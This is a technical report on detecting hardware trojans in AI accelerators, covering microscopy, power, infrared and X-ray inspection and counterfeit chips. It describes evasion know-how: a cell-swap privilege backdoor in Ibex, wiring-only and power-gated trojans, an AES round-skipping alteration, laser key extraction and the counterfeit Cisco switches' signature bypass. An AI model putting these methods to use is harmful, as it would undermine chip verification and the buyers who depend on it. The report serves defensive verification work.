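An inspector who sees a set of vias *V* has to decide whether the cell is of type *A* or type *B*. In the paper's model, the probability of seeing *V* if the cell is of type *R* is proportional to

*p*_match^*m* · *p*_miss^*u*,

where *m* is the number of vias that match the pattern for *R*, *u* is the number that do not, and the two values of *p* describe how reliable the images are. The best test compares this probability for *A* with the probability for *B*.

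If *A* and *B* have identical patterns, they have the same *m* and *u*, so the two probabilities are equal for any image and the inspector can only guess. A sharper image would not help, because the vias are in the same positions in both cells. Flagging every such cell would cause thousands of false alarms, and clearing them all would let every exchange through.

Sharper images could help with pairs of cells that have a similarity score of 0.99 and differ by a single via. The sixth to tenth most similar pairs at 28 nanometres are like this, and the method already handles them much better than the top five.

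Cells with identical vias must still differ physically somewhere, because they compute different functions. An inspector could look for the difference in the lowest metal layer from the front of the chip, but the preparation would be harder, and Dorschel and colleagues expect little or no visible difference there for cells like the 90-nanometre XOR–XNOR pair. Dopant-sensitive imaging might distinguish some pairs but would cost more. The researchers therefore limit their finding to images like those in the dataset.

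They predict that the problem will get worse on more advanced processes, because packing transistors more tightly makes cells more regular. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single 28-nanometre library compared with three older ones, and the 65-nanometre library had more highly similar pairs than the 40-nanometre one. For an accelerator made on a newer process, anyone with the foundry's drawings of its cells can test the prediction more directly by calculating the scores from the drawings, without a microscope.

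### A backdoor made from two cells

To show what a saboteur could do with such pairs, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. They swapped inverters and buffers in two places in the 28-nanometre version, and swapped XOR and XNOR gates in three places in the 65-nanometre version. With these changes, the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a privileged operation always allows it.

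The swapped cells connect to the wires in the same places, so the saboteur would not have to reroute anything. The backdoor also adds no cells, so a tightly packed layout would not prevent it.

The team produced complete layouts of both versions but did not manufacture them. They used existing images of the same cell types to judge what an inspector would see. The 65-nanometre version is less convincing because no pair of cells in that library was identical, so better images might reveal the exchanges.

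The backdoor's main weakness is that it has no trigger. Any program that attempts a forbidden operation will succeed, so a tester could discover the backdoor by trying one. The equivalent in a root of trust might be a firmware check that accepts every signature, which a tester could expose by giving the chip firmware with an invalid signature. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a stealthier version would need a trigger, which would take more skill and significantly more exchanges.

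Imaging and functional testing could therefore work well together. A saboteur who expects every cell to be inspected cannot add a 64-bit trigger to the layout, and would have to create one by inverting existing signals. The Ibex experiment does not show whether that is possible.

### Banning the look-alike cells

A designer can block these exchanges by telling the design software not to use the nine cell types. A saboteur could still insert one from the foundry's library, but the design would no longer contain the cells it resembles, so it would look different from whatever the file lists at that position.

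The ban had very little effect on the 28-nanometre Ibex design. Each of the nine types comes in eight variants, so the team excluded 72 cells. This increased the area by 0.013%, the delay by 0.047% and the power by 0.022%. The software can usually build the same logic in other ways, for example by using a different size of inverter or by combining other gates to replace an XNOR.

The area overhead might be larger on an accelerator. The Ibex design had a target speed of only 50 megahertz, while data-centre GPUs run at more than a gigahertz, which leaves less time in each clock cycle to accommodate an awkward substitute. Even if the overhead were 100 times as high, it would be only 1.3%.

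The designer has to impose the ban before the factory makes the masks, so it would not help with accelerators already in use. A foundry could also solve the problem for all its customers by giving each cell in its library a unique via pattern, as Dorschel and colleagues recommend.

### Attacks outside the trials

Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the original layout is free of trojans, so neither method would catch a trojan already in the layout file. This is a serious gap when the chip's maker answers to the prover's government.

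The 2026 study also limits the attacker to swapping one cell from the foundry's library for another. It excludes dopant changes, altered processing steps and any mask changes other than cell swaps. Dorschel and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do anything. The limited attacker is still realistic, because one employee with access to the layout file could swap cells alone. But a government that controls the foundry would not be limited to cell swaps, and could order the dopant trojans that Becker and colleagues designed.

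The comparison also misses changes to the wiring, because images from the back of the chip show the cells but not the layers of wires that connect them. If a saboteur left every cell in place and only rerouted a wire, the comparison would not detect it. To find such a change, an inspector would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time, image each one, and reconstruct the connections. The upper layers would go faster because their features are larger.

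### Imaging an entire accelerator

The chip inside NVIDIA's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. The largest area in the 2023 trial was about 2 square millimetres. At the rate the team achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, imaging the H100 would take

(814 mm² / 0.962 mm²) × 36 hours ≈ 30,500 hours,

or about 3.5 years on one microscope. The rates for the other three chips give between 1.2 and 4.7 years. The slowest rate came from the 40-nanometre chip, so the microscope's settings evidently mattered as well as the size of the features.

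The H100 would need more detailed images, because its features are much smaller. The 28-nanometre chip had about 1.5 million cells per square millimetre. If a gate averages four transistors, the H100, with 80 billion transistors, has about 25 million gates per square millimetre, or 16 times as many. Each pixel would then have to be a quarter as wide to show a gate in the same detail. If the time per pixel stayed the same, the job would take 16 times as long, or 56 years. This estimate is rough, partly because much of the chip is memory, which is denser than other circuits.

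With 20 microscopes working on different regions, the 3.5 years would fall to about two months and the 56 years to just under three.

Faster microscopes would make a much bigger difference. ZEISS, a German manufacturer, sells a model that scans with 91 electron beams at once. ZEISS says it takes about three hours to scan a square centimetre with pixels 3.5 nanometres wide. At that speed, an H100 would take about 24 hours. The images in the 2023 trial had pixels roughly 4 to 5 nanometres wide, judging by the size of the dataset and assuming one byte per pixel. The 91-beam microscope could therefore provide similar detail more than a thousand times as fast.

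At its normal pixel rate, the same microscope would take about nine days to image the H100, if the chip needs pixels about 1.2 nanometres wide and the microscope can resolve such small features. Engineers using a multi-beam microscope on a 10-nanometre chip could make out individual vias, but the chip's features were already difficult to image.

*A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) reports that a faster prototype captured 1.7 billion pixels of a graphics processor, each 5 nanometres wide, in 0.6 seconds. At that speed, scanning an H100 would take a little over three hours, not counting the time to move the chip between images.

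These speeds cover only the scanning, and they come from the manufacturer, since Nickell and Zeidler also work for ZEISS. A fast scan collects fewer electrons per pixel, which tends to make the image noisier. The inspector would also have to expose the cells evenly over an area about 390 times the largest in the trial. This looks feasible, since engineers have thinned entire 10-nanometre chips with great precision, but the two studies give no detection rates for any process newer than 28 nanometres.

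### False alarms on a large chip

Once imaging is fast, human review of false alarms may become the slowest step. The 2026 method raised 91 false alarms among the 1.47 million cells of the 28-nanometre chip, or about 62 per million. An H100 has perhaps 20 billion gates, so the same rate would produce about 1.2 million false alarms. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 3,400 hours, or less than two years of one person's working time. The 2023 method's rate would produce nearly 5 million false alarms, which would take almost 14,000 hours to review.

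A verifier could reduce this work by imaging two chips made with the same masks. A trojan in the masks would appear on both chips, while dust would land in different places on each. If false alarms occurred independently, only about 80 cells would be falsely flagged on both chips. The real number would be higher because some cells are hard to classify on any chip, but people could concentrate on the cells flagged twice. The second chip would also show any cells that dirt had hidden on the first.

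The images would take up a substantial but manageable amount of storage. Images of an H100 would fill about 44 terabytes at the trial's level of detail, or about 700 terabytes with pixels a quarter as wide.

### Inspecting only the root of trust

The verifier could avoid most of this work by imaging only the root of trust. If it contains 1 million gates, as assumed earlier for dopant imaging, it would occupy about 0.04 square millimetres at the H100's average density.

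| Microscope and pixel width | Whole H100 | Root of trust with 1 million gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial, same pixels | 3.5 years | 1.5 hours |
| 2023 trial, pixels a quarter as wide | 56 years | 24 hours |
| 91 beams, 3.5 nm pixels | 24 hours | 4 seconds |
| 91 beams, 1.2 nm pixels | 9 days | 37 seconds |

Even the ordinary microscope would need only about a day to scan the root of trust. The inspection would produce roughly 60 to 250 false alarms, which one person could review in under an hour. If the root of trust were ten times as large, scanning would take ten days and review less than a day. With a multi-beam microscope, preparing the chip and aligning the images would probably take longer than scanning. These estimates assume that the method works as well on the H100's process as it did at 28 nanometres.

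A saboteur who expects this plan will put the trojan somewhere else. For instance, a trojan in the circuits that deliver firmware might send the approved version to the root of trust for measurement and a different version to the processor that runs it. The plan would also miss trojans like the one Warnecke and colleagues built, which sit in the circuits that run the AI model.

The verifier could extend the inspection to the circuits that load firmware, control debugging and connect the root of trust to the rest of the chip. Choosing these circuits would require a detailed understanding of the design, which the reduced layout file does not provide.

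The verifier could also inspect other regions at random, but a single inspection of 5% of the remaining area would have only a 5% chance of including a trojan confined to one spot. If all the chips come from the same masks, the verifier can image a different region of a different chip in each round and eventually cover the whole design. At 5% per round, that would take 20 rounds and destroy at most 20 chips for each set of masks.

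## Trials of power, infrared and X-ray inspection

A chip cannot be used again after an inspector takes it apart for electron microscopy. A later addition to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests X-ray and infrared imaging to avoid this loss. If a test leaves the chip working, the verifier can test every accelerator instead of a sample, and can repeat the test later to check that nobody has swapped any of them.

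### Power fingerprints

The cheapest such test measures the chip from outside while it runs. The idea goes back to *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), in which Agrawal and colleagues adapted a codebreaking technique for working out secret keys from a chip's power consumption. They proposed recording the power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of clean chips, modelling the noise, and using the resulting pattern as a fingerprint for that type of chip.

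In simulations, the method found trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the chips' design. Like Du and colleagues' method, this one could miss a trojan in an H100, because even a ten-thousandth of that chip is far more circuitry than a trojan needs.

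In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) tested a modern form of power side-channel detection on an Atmel XMEGA, a small microcontroller that might monitor the battery or enable the motors in a drone. They tampered with the chip's firmware rather than its silicon, so the trial is only indirect evidence about hardware trojans.

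The chip encrypted data with AES while an instrument measured the current through a resistor in its power supply. The team recorded 2,000 power traces with clean firmware and 2,000 with firmware containing four kinds of tampering, then 1,000 more for each kind separately. They trained two neural networks on 1,600 of the clean traces. One learned to produce fake traces and the other learned to tell them from real ones. The second network could then score how unusual a new trace was. The team used the remaining 400 clean traces to set the alarm threshold.

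| Tampering | Traces flagged at 1% false positives | Traces flagged at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra computation triggered by one input value | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in each output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that the test never used | 0% | 0% |

The team describes its main result as detecting 93.2% of tampered devices, but all the traces came from one device in one session. A tester can record many traces from a chip, which should make detection easier. With the flipped bit, 100 traces would produce about 53 alarms, compared with about one for clean firmware. But with only one chip, the team could not measure how many false alarms ordinary variation between chips would cause.

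The team describes its result for the hidden command as chance-level, but reports a score of 0 on a scale where guessing would give 0.5. If that score is a real measurement, every tampered trace looked more normal than every clean one. Something other than the tampering, such as a change in temperature, may then have differed between the recordings, and it could have affected the other results too.

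Thummala and colleagues present the method as a quick screen that sends suspicious chips for closer inspection. Recording takes minutes. The test cannot locate an alteration on the chip, and it covers only operations that the chip performs during the test. The model also needs clean examples of the same chip and may need retraining after a firmware update, which would be inconvenient for accelerators that are updated often.

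A dormant trojan can also avoid drawing power. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed one that uses power gating, a standard way to cut the supply to an idle part of a chip, and showed that it could evade advanced fingerprinting until it activated. For a verifier, power measurement seems most useful for spotting a few chips that differ from the rest of a large stock. If every chip contains the same trojan, the fingerprint will include it.

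### Looking through silicon

Silicon absorbs light if each photon has enough energy to free an electron in the crystal, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths beyond about 1,100 nanometres, in the infrared.

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer known as bunnie, uses infrared light to inspect chips that are already on a circuit board. Huang (2023) explains in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that ordinary digital cameras can detect some infrared once their infrared-blocking filter is removed. A lamp shines through the back of the chip, and the camera records the light reflected by the lowest layers of metal. At 1,000 nanometres the signal is about 100 times weaker than with visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds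 compensate for this.

The main limitation is resolution. The smallest detail a microscope can separate is roughly

*d* = λ/(2NA),

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. A silicon lens pressed against the back of the chip can raise it to about 3, because light has a shorter wavelength inside silicon.

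According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, advanced chips can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, or 100 per square micrometre. The H100 has almost exactly this density. For Huang's wavelength of 1,070 nanometres, the formula gives the following.

| Lens | NA | Smallest detail | Transistors in a square of that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lens in air | 0.5 | 1,070 nm | About 110 |
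| Very good lens in air | 0.95 | 563 nm | About 30 |
| Silicon lens touching the chip | 3 | 178 nm | About 3 |

A typical gate on an H100 is about 200 nanometres across, so even the best lens would show it as little more than a dot. The vias that Dorschel and colleagues used to identify cells would be invisible.

### What infrared can find

In his 2024 slides, *IRIS*, bunnie ranks alterations by how hard they are to see. Infrared images should easily reveal an added block, such as a small processor with a few kilobytes of memory. He gives the example of a network chip modified to record traffic and send it out on a secret signal, an attack he estimates would cost less than $300,000 up front. On an accelerator's circuit board, support chips made on older processes would be much easier to inspect with infrared than the accelerator itself.

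He rates an addition of 10 to 100 logic cells as "probably detectable", because a saboteur who simply reruns the layout software would move many other cells too, though a careful one could keep the original cells in place. On a 22-nanometre chip, gates appear as fuzzy blobs that vary with the type of gate, and he was training software to count them.

Infrared inspection would miss a change confined to the wiring above the lowest layers. AES-256 scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a chip typically runs them by sending the data through one circuit repeatedly. The slides describe a small change to the control wires that lets only two of the rounds affect the output. The chip still runs all 14, so its timing and power use look normal, and it can still decrypt whatever it encrypts. The saboteur might only have to move some vias. A tester who can load a known key would catch this by checking the output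 against standard AES, but not if the key has to remain secret inside the chip.

Huang therefore wants to combine imaging with self-tests. A trojan needs extra circuitry to fake the answers, and the designer can make the test depend on so many stored bits that this circuitry would be large enough to see. He estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nanometres, where the extra logic would cover several square micrometres. On an H100, 4 square micrometres holds about 100 gates, so the test would have to be considerably harder to fake.

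The newest results concern the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip with partly public source code and a package chosen to allow infrared inspection. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang checked the chip's memory using images that Fail Sec Labs took with an expensive laser microscope. Hidden memory would help a saboteur because start-up checks that clear or hash the known memory would skip it.

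The number of memory blocks matched the source code, and the columns in each block were clear enough to count. Individual cells and rows were too small to see. Huang concludes that with inspection, a saboteur could hide at most a few dozen bytes of memory, down from several kilobytes. Adding even one row would require a custom memory design, and he calls seeing it in an infrared scan a coin toss. A few dozen bytes could still hold a copy of a secret key, or most of the 30 replacement parameters in Warnecke and colleagues' trojan if each took one byte.

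The equipment is cheaper than that for other methods. Huang's manual version costs less than €300 and an automatic one about €5,000. The automatic version takes roughly 200 overlapping images of a chip of about 24 square millimetres, and focusing each image takes up to ten seconds. At that rate, an H100 would need about 7,000 images and 19 hours, not including the time to compare them. Ordinary image-stitching software makes errors on repetitive chip patterns, so Huang wrote his own.

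The method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed, preferably thinned and polished, and the silicon is lightly doped, because heavy doping scatters the light. Huang's slides list TSMC-style chips as suitable, so the method may work on NVIDIA's GPUs. The inspector would still have to remove the cooler, which covers the surface to be imaged.

Huang also assumes that both clean and altered versions of the chip are in circulation, so their images will differ. To find a trojan in the masks, the inspector needs the layout file instead. Neither method reveals changes to dopants, which are invisible to infrared.

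### Reading logic states with a laser

A laser can reveal a working chip's stored data as well as its structure. In thermal laser stimulation, a focused infrared beam heats one spot on the chip. The heat produces a tiny voltage where different materials meet (the Seebeck effect), which changes the supply current. The size of that change depends on whether nearby transistors are on or off, so scanning the beam across a memory can reveal its bits. Other instruments measure the reflected beam, which varies slightly with the voltage on the transistor it hits.

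Huang credits a 2018 experiment by Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues as one of the inspirations for his own work. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, they scanned an FPGA through its back with a Hamamatsu microscope that cost roughly a million dollars, aiming to extract a key. Huang suggests using thermal laser stimulation for verification, with a camera to find the right spot and a laser to probe it.

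A verifier could in principle stop the chip's clock, use a laser to read every stored bit in a circuit, and compare the bits with a simulation of the design. This would reveal an extra memory cell even if it looked like a normal one. But the laser has the same resolution limit as the camera, so on an H100 its spot would usually cover several gates.

Laser inspection also creates a new risk for attestation, because an inspector who can read the stored bits may be able to read the attestation key. The prover could reasonably fear that the verifier would be able to forge reports. The prover could also use the same equipment to copy the key out of its own chips. A chip designed to resist laser attacks would protect the key better but would be harder to inspect.

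### How X-ray ptychography works

X-rays have wavelengths short enough to show individual wires, and they pass through metal as well as silicon. But X-ray lenses can't form a sharp enough image directly. Ptychography avoids this problem by computing the image from diffraction patterns, the patterns of light and dark that waves make after passing through an object.

The instrument sends a coherent beam, whose waves move in step, through a small spot on the chip. A detector several metres behind it records the pattern. The beam then moves to a spot that partly overlaps the first, and the process repeats. If *P* describes the beam, *O* describes how the chip alters it, and **r**_j is the position of spot *j*, the detector records

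*I*_j = |F[*P*(**r** − **r**_j) · *O*(**r**)]|²,

where F is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component waves. Squaring the size of the result discards the phase, the information about how the waves line up, so many different structures could produce any one pattern. The overlap solves this problem because the same piece of the chip has to explain several patterns at once. A computer adjusts *O* and *P* until they fit all the measurements. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

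In *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and colleagues (2017) used this method to image part of an Intel processor, made on a 22-nanometre process, at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. They worked at the Swiss Light Source, a building-sized X-ray source. IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* reported that the measurements took about 24 hours, processing took about as long, and the transistors still looked blurry. Despite the paper's title, the method was not entirely non-destructive, because the team cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of the chip so that X-rays could pass through it from every side.

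The same group then built an instrument for flat samples. It tilts the chip and rotates it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, so the beam never has to pass through the chip edge-on (Levi and Aeppli, 2022, *The Naked Chip*). This technique, called laminography, can zoom in on one region without cutting it out. Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues (2020), in *LamNI*, report a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process, in a volume of about 49 × 49 × 8 micrometres.

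As a test, Levi and Aeppli's team put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer and compared the file with the X-ray image. The difference was immediately obvious. The test showed that X-rays can check wiring, which is not visible in images taken from the back of a chip. But it used only one flaw, which the team had planted themselves, so it provides little evidence about detection rates.

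The sharpest images came in 2024, when Aidukas and colleagues reached a resolution of 4 nanometres. They replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let them correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Physics Today (2024) gives the collection time as 40 hours, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the chip as an AMD Ryzen processor made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. At the team's rate of 14,000 resolution elements a second, 40 hours covers about 130 cubic micrometres.

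Work since then has mostly aimed to get more out of the data. *BeST* (2026) presents a new reconstruction method and tests it on a 40-nanometre STM32 microcontroller at the PETRA III source in Hamburg. The image consists of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide, although the true resolution may be coarser. Each scan combined 2,116 diffraction patterns.

### How long an accelerator would take

Each of these experiments covered far less than a whole accelerator. The last column below scales each one up to the H100's 814 square millimetres. For the 4-nanometre scan, it assumes a depth of 5 micrometres, enough to cover the transistors and lower wiring.

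| Experiment | Chip | Resolution | Region imaged | Hours | Whole H100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, 2017 | Intel, 22 nm | 14.6 nm | 10 µm wide | 24 | 28,000 years |
| Laminography, wide view | 16 nm | 500 nm | 0.3 × 0.3 mm | 30 | 31 years |
| Laminography, close-up | 16 nm | 19 nm | 40 µm wide | 60 | 3,500 years |
| Burst method, 2024 | AMD, 7 nm | 4 nm | About 130 µm³ | 40 | 140,000 years |

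Brighter X-ray sources would make scans much faster. *SLS-2*, a description of the Swiss Light Source's upgrade, projects about 40 times as many coherent X-rays at the energies these experiments need. Physics Today therefore suggests that the 40-hour scan could in theory take one hour. Even with that speedup, scanning an H100 would take about 3,600 years at 4 nanometres, or 87 years at 19 nanometres.

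Levi and Aeppli hope that better sources and optics will eventually increase the flux 10,000-fold. Applied to the 19-nanometre scan, this would cut the time for an H100 to about four months. In slides for GOMACTech (2020), a microelectronics conference, their team is more cautious. With the same increase, it expects to image one square millimetre at 50 nanometres in 30 hours, which works out at 2.8 years for an H100. A coarser scan should be faster, so the two estimates are inconsistent. The team seems to have extrapolated the slower estimate from the wide view, which was much less efficient.

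Besides flux, settling time limits scan speed. The laminography instrument moves the chip in steps of about 1.5 micrometres and takes up to 40 milliseconds to settle after each one. Covering an H100 from a single angle would take 360 million steps, or up to 168 days of settling time alone, and a three-dimensional image needs many angles. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) describes a method that avoids these stops by moving the sample continuously. It recorded up to 273 square micrometres a second. At that rate, one view of an H100 would take about 35 days. The method also imaged a cube 20 micrometres wide in three dimensions in less than three hours. At that pace, the whole chip would take roughly 700 years.

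Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They propose using chips' flat layers to take fewer measurements, which would also reduce the X-ray dose.

Imaging only the root of trust is much more realistic. If it has 1 million gates and occupies 0.04 square millimetres, as assumed earlier, a 19-nanometre scan would take about two months at the original rate, or a day and a half with 40 times the flux. A 4-nanometre scan would take seven years at the original rate, or about two months with the higher flux. The verifier would probably want the sharper scan, because the wires of leading processors are only tens of nanometres apart, according to Levi and Aeppli. An electron microscope could scan the same area within a day, but would destroy the chip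 and miss most of the wiring.

### X-rays without a synchrotron

The Swiss Light Source is one of perhaps 15 similarly bright sources, so most verifiers would have to ship chips to one of them. Huang objects that a courier could swap or alter a chip on the way back. Rival states would also have to agree on whose facility to use. An instrument that fits in an ordinary laboratory would avoid both problems.

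NIST, working with Sandia National Laboratories, has built an X-ray scanner from a modified electron microscope. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) explains that a layer of platinum on the chip emits X-rays where the electron beam hits it. These X-rays spread out as they pass through the chip, so a distant detector records an enlarged shadow. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, with a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres.

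The same region had taken about 240 hours with the previous detector, and the team calculates that a scan of less than two hours would have given comparable images. Imaging an H100 would still take about 2,600 years at the rate achieved, or about 500 years at the two-hour rate. The resolution was enough for the chip's 160-nanometre wires, but an H100 has much finer wires. Imaging those would take even longer because, as Fonseca and colleagues note, a sharper reconstruction needs more photons.

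The US intelligence research agency IARPA set its RAVEN programme a far more ambitious target of imaging every layer of one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. At that rate, imaging an H100 would take about 200 days, which would be slow but useful if all the chips came from the same masks. The published NIST results still fall far short of the target.

### Thickness, packaging and radiation

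Whether an accelerator would still work after an X-ray scan is uncertain, mainly because of its thickness. Levi and Aeppli give the penetration depth of their beam as about 30 micrometres, while Holler and colleagues consider samples up to about 100 micrometres thick feasible, depending on the material. A standard wafer is about 775 micrometres thick. For a chip of thickness *t* whose rotation axis is at an angle θ to the beam, the X-rays travel a distance of

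*t*/cos θ.

The laminography instrument uses an angle of 61°, so the beam would have to cross about 1.6 millimetres of silicon. The inspector would first have to thin the chip drastically. *BeST* used X-rays with about twice the energy, which penetrate further, but that team also thinned its chip from the back. Table-top imaging needed even more preparation, and Fonseca and colleagues reduced the silicon to 8.6 micrometres and removed all but six circuit layers.

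Thinned chips can work, but an accelerator produces a lot of heat and needs firm contact with its cooler, so putting one back into service after thinning would take considerable engineering work.

Size is another obstacle. The laminography instrument can scan an area of 12 × 12 millimetres, less than a fifth of an H100. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes scanning large samples in sections and stitching the scans together, which could help if the instrument has room for the whole package. Newer accelerators will be even harder to scan. According to Chip Scale Review (2026), AI processors have reached the maximum size of a single chip, so manufacturers are combining several chips in one package.

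Those packages also contain stacks of memory chips. An X-ray beam would have to pass through the whole stack, and the computer would have to separate overlapping layers from several chips. Infrared would show only the chip nearest the camera, because its metal wiring blocks the ones below. A trojan in the bottom chip, which controls access to the memory above it, could therefore escape inspection even if the processor was clean.

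Finally, X-rays can damage the chips they inspect. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform a chip. Smaller doses can trap electric charge in its insulating layers and change the voltage at which its transistors switch. Sharper images need more photons and therefore a higher dose. A verifier who wanted to return chips to service would first have to scan spare chips and check that they worked reliably for months afterwards.

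The table compares these methods with the electron-microscope inspection described earlier.

| Method | What it can show | Does the chip survive? | What it needs for comparison | Largest area shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | Unusual activity during the test, but not its location | Yes | Readings from clean chips | One small microcontroller |
| Infrared camera | Memory blocks and large groups of gates | Yes, if the back is exposed | Clean images or the layout file | A chip 8 mm wide |
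| Laser probing | Stored bits, possibly including secret keys | Usually | A simulation of the design | Key memory of an FPGA |
| Electron microscope, from the back | Individual cells and their vias | No | The layout file | 2.09 mm² |
| X-rays at a synchrotron | Wiring in every layer, and transistors at 4 nm | Not after cutting; uncertain after thinning | The layout file | 0.09 mm² at 500 nm; 40 µm wide at 19 nm |
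| Table-top X-rays | Wires about 160 nm wide | Unlikely after the preparation used so far | The layout file | About 25 × 10 µm |

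## Counterfeit chips and copied keys in the field

Researchers built or simulated most known hardware trojans to test defences, but counterfeit chips turn up in real supply chains every year. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, defines counterfeiting as misrepresenting a part's identity or pedigree, so it can include genuine chips with genuine keys as well as crude fakes (GAO, 2012).

### Five kinds of counterfeit

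| Kind | What the seller misrepresents | Does the chip hold a certified key? | Would attestation expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked | The model, grade or date printed on a real chip | At most the key of the chip it really is | Yes, if the label names a different model |
| Recycled | A used chip, sold as new | Yes, its original key | No |
| Cloned | Another manufacturer's copy, sold as the original | No, unless the cloner also copied a key | Yes, unless the cloner copied a key |
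| Overproduced | Surplus chips that the factory made without permission | Possibly, if the factory also certifies keys | Only if the surplus has no certified key |
| Falsely documented | A genuine chip's origin, test results or buyer | Yes | No |

Remarking fails because a new label does not change the chip's certificate. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI computing, NVIDIA's attestation lets a remote party check that a GPU is a Hopper-generation part made by NVIDIA. A cheaper GPU with an H100 label could not pass this check, but an H100 with a false date code probably would.

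A recycled chip passes attestation because its key is in the silicon and stays with the chip when it moves to another circuit board. This matters for an agreement if the prover reports scrapping some accelerators and then puts them back to work. Overproduced chips create a similar problem even if they would fail attestation, because a prover could buy them secretly and never present them for it.

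### What the counts measure

The best-known official count of suspected counterfeit parts covers the US military's supply chain in 2009 and 2010. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012) found 1,800 suspect cases. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), they involved more than a million individual parts. The committee followed 100 of the cases back through their suppliers and traced 70% of the suspect parts to China.

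Live Science's *These US Weapons Suspected of Counterfeit Parts* notes that the committee had looked at just one part of the supply chain. Reuters (2012) reported the committee's conclusion that the Pentagon did not know the scope or impact of the problem. In ABC News' *Senate Homes in on China’s Role in Counterfeit Parts* (2011), Senator John McCain asked how many fakes the military had missed if it had caught a million.

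The latest industry figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic parts. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 reported parts in 2025, down 29.1% from the year before. Most of the fall is due to a single batch of 248 fan assemblies reported by the US government, which Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* includes in the 2024 total of 1,055. Without that batch, the fall was about 7%.

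ERAI publishes reports that companies voluntarily send it, without naming the companies. It does not inspect the market itself. In 2025, independent distributors sent 48% of the reports, test laboratories 32%, and the original chipmakers only 4%. About 31% of the reported parts were classed as nonconforming rather than as suspected fakes, often because a company had run only an electrical test.

The number of reports depends on several things besides the number of fakes:

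reports = fakes × share inspected × share recognised × share reported.

If buyers inspect a tenth of the fakes, recognise half of those and report a fifth of what they recognise, one fake in a hundred is reported. A fall in reports could mean fewer fakes, fewer inspections, fakes that are harder to recognise, or more companies returning bad parts without reporting them.

ERAI's data suggest that counterfeits can be hard to recognize. Of the suspect counterfeits reported in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test, 12% had failed one, and the rest apparently came with no electrical result. Two-thirds of those with a result had therefore passed. Akhoundov suspects that the real proportion is higher because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports.

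Global chip sales rose by about 26% in 2025 without a matching rise in reports to ERAI. Akhoundov suggests that AI components drove much of the growth and are harder to counterfeit, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that data-centre operators who buy directly from a manufacturer have little contact with the distributors and laboratories that send ERAI most of its reports.

Government figures have similar limits. The Department of Energy (2025) searched its central incident system for suspect and counterfeit items between January 2004 and July 2025, but the system would not include a fake that nobody at a site recognised.

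GAO came closer to sampling by making test purchases. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Levin, McCain* (2012) describes how GAO created a fictitious company, which investigators used to buy parts on internet purchasing platforms. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that they found suspect counterfeits there. Test purchases can give a true rate because the buyer knows how many parts it checked in total. But the rate would apply only to those platforms and the parts GAO chose to order, and it would reveal little about accelerators.

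### The counterfeit Cisco switches

In autumn 2019, an IT company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade. While negotiating replacements, it learned that the switches were suspected counterfeits. The security firm F-Secure then took two of them apart and compared them with a genuine one. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes the findings.

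When the genuine switch starts, a security processor and the start-up code check that the software has a valid signature, and Cisco's software then checks that the hardware is authentic. The counterfeiters wanted to run Cisco's software without the hardware check. To remove that check, they had to alter signed software, so they first had to defeat the signature check.

One switch, Counterfeit A, had a small extra circuit on the underside of its processor board, wired to a memory chip that held start-up code. The circuit changed certain bytes as the security processor read them. It exploited a previously unknown flaw, also present in the genuine switch, that let the processor verify one version of the code and run another. After Cisco's software passed its signature check, the altered code patched it in working memory.

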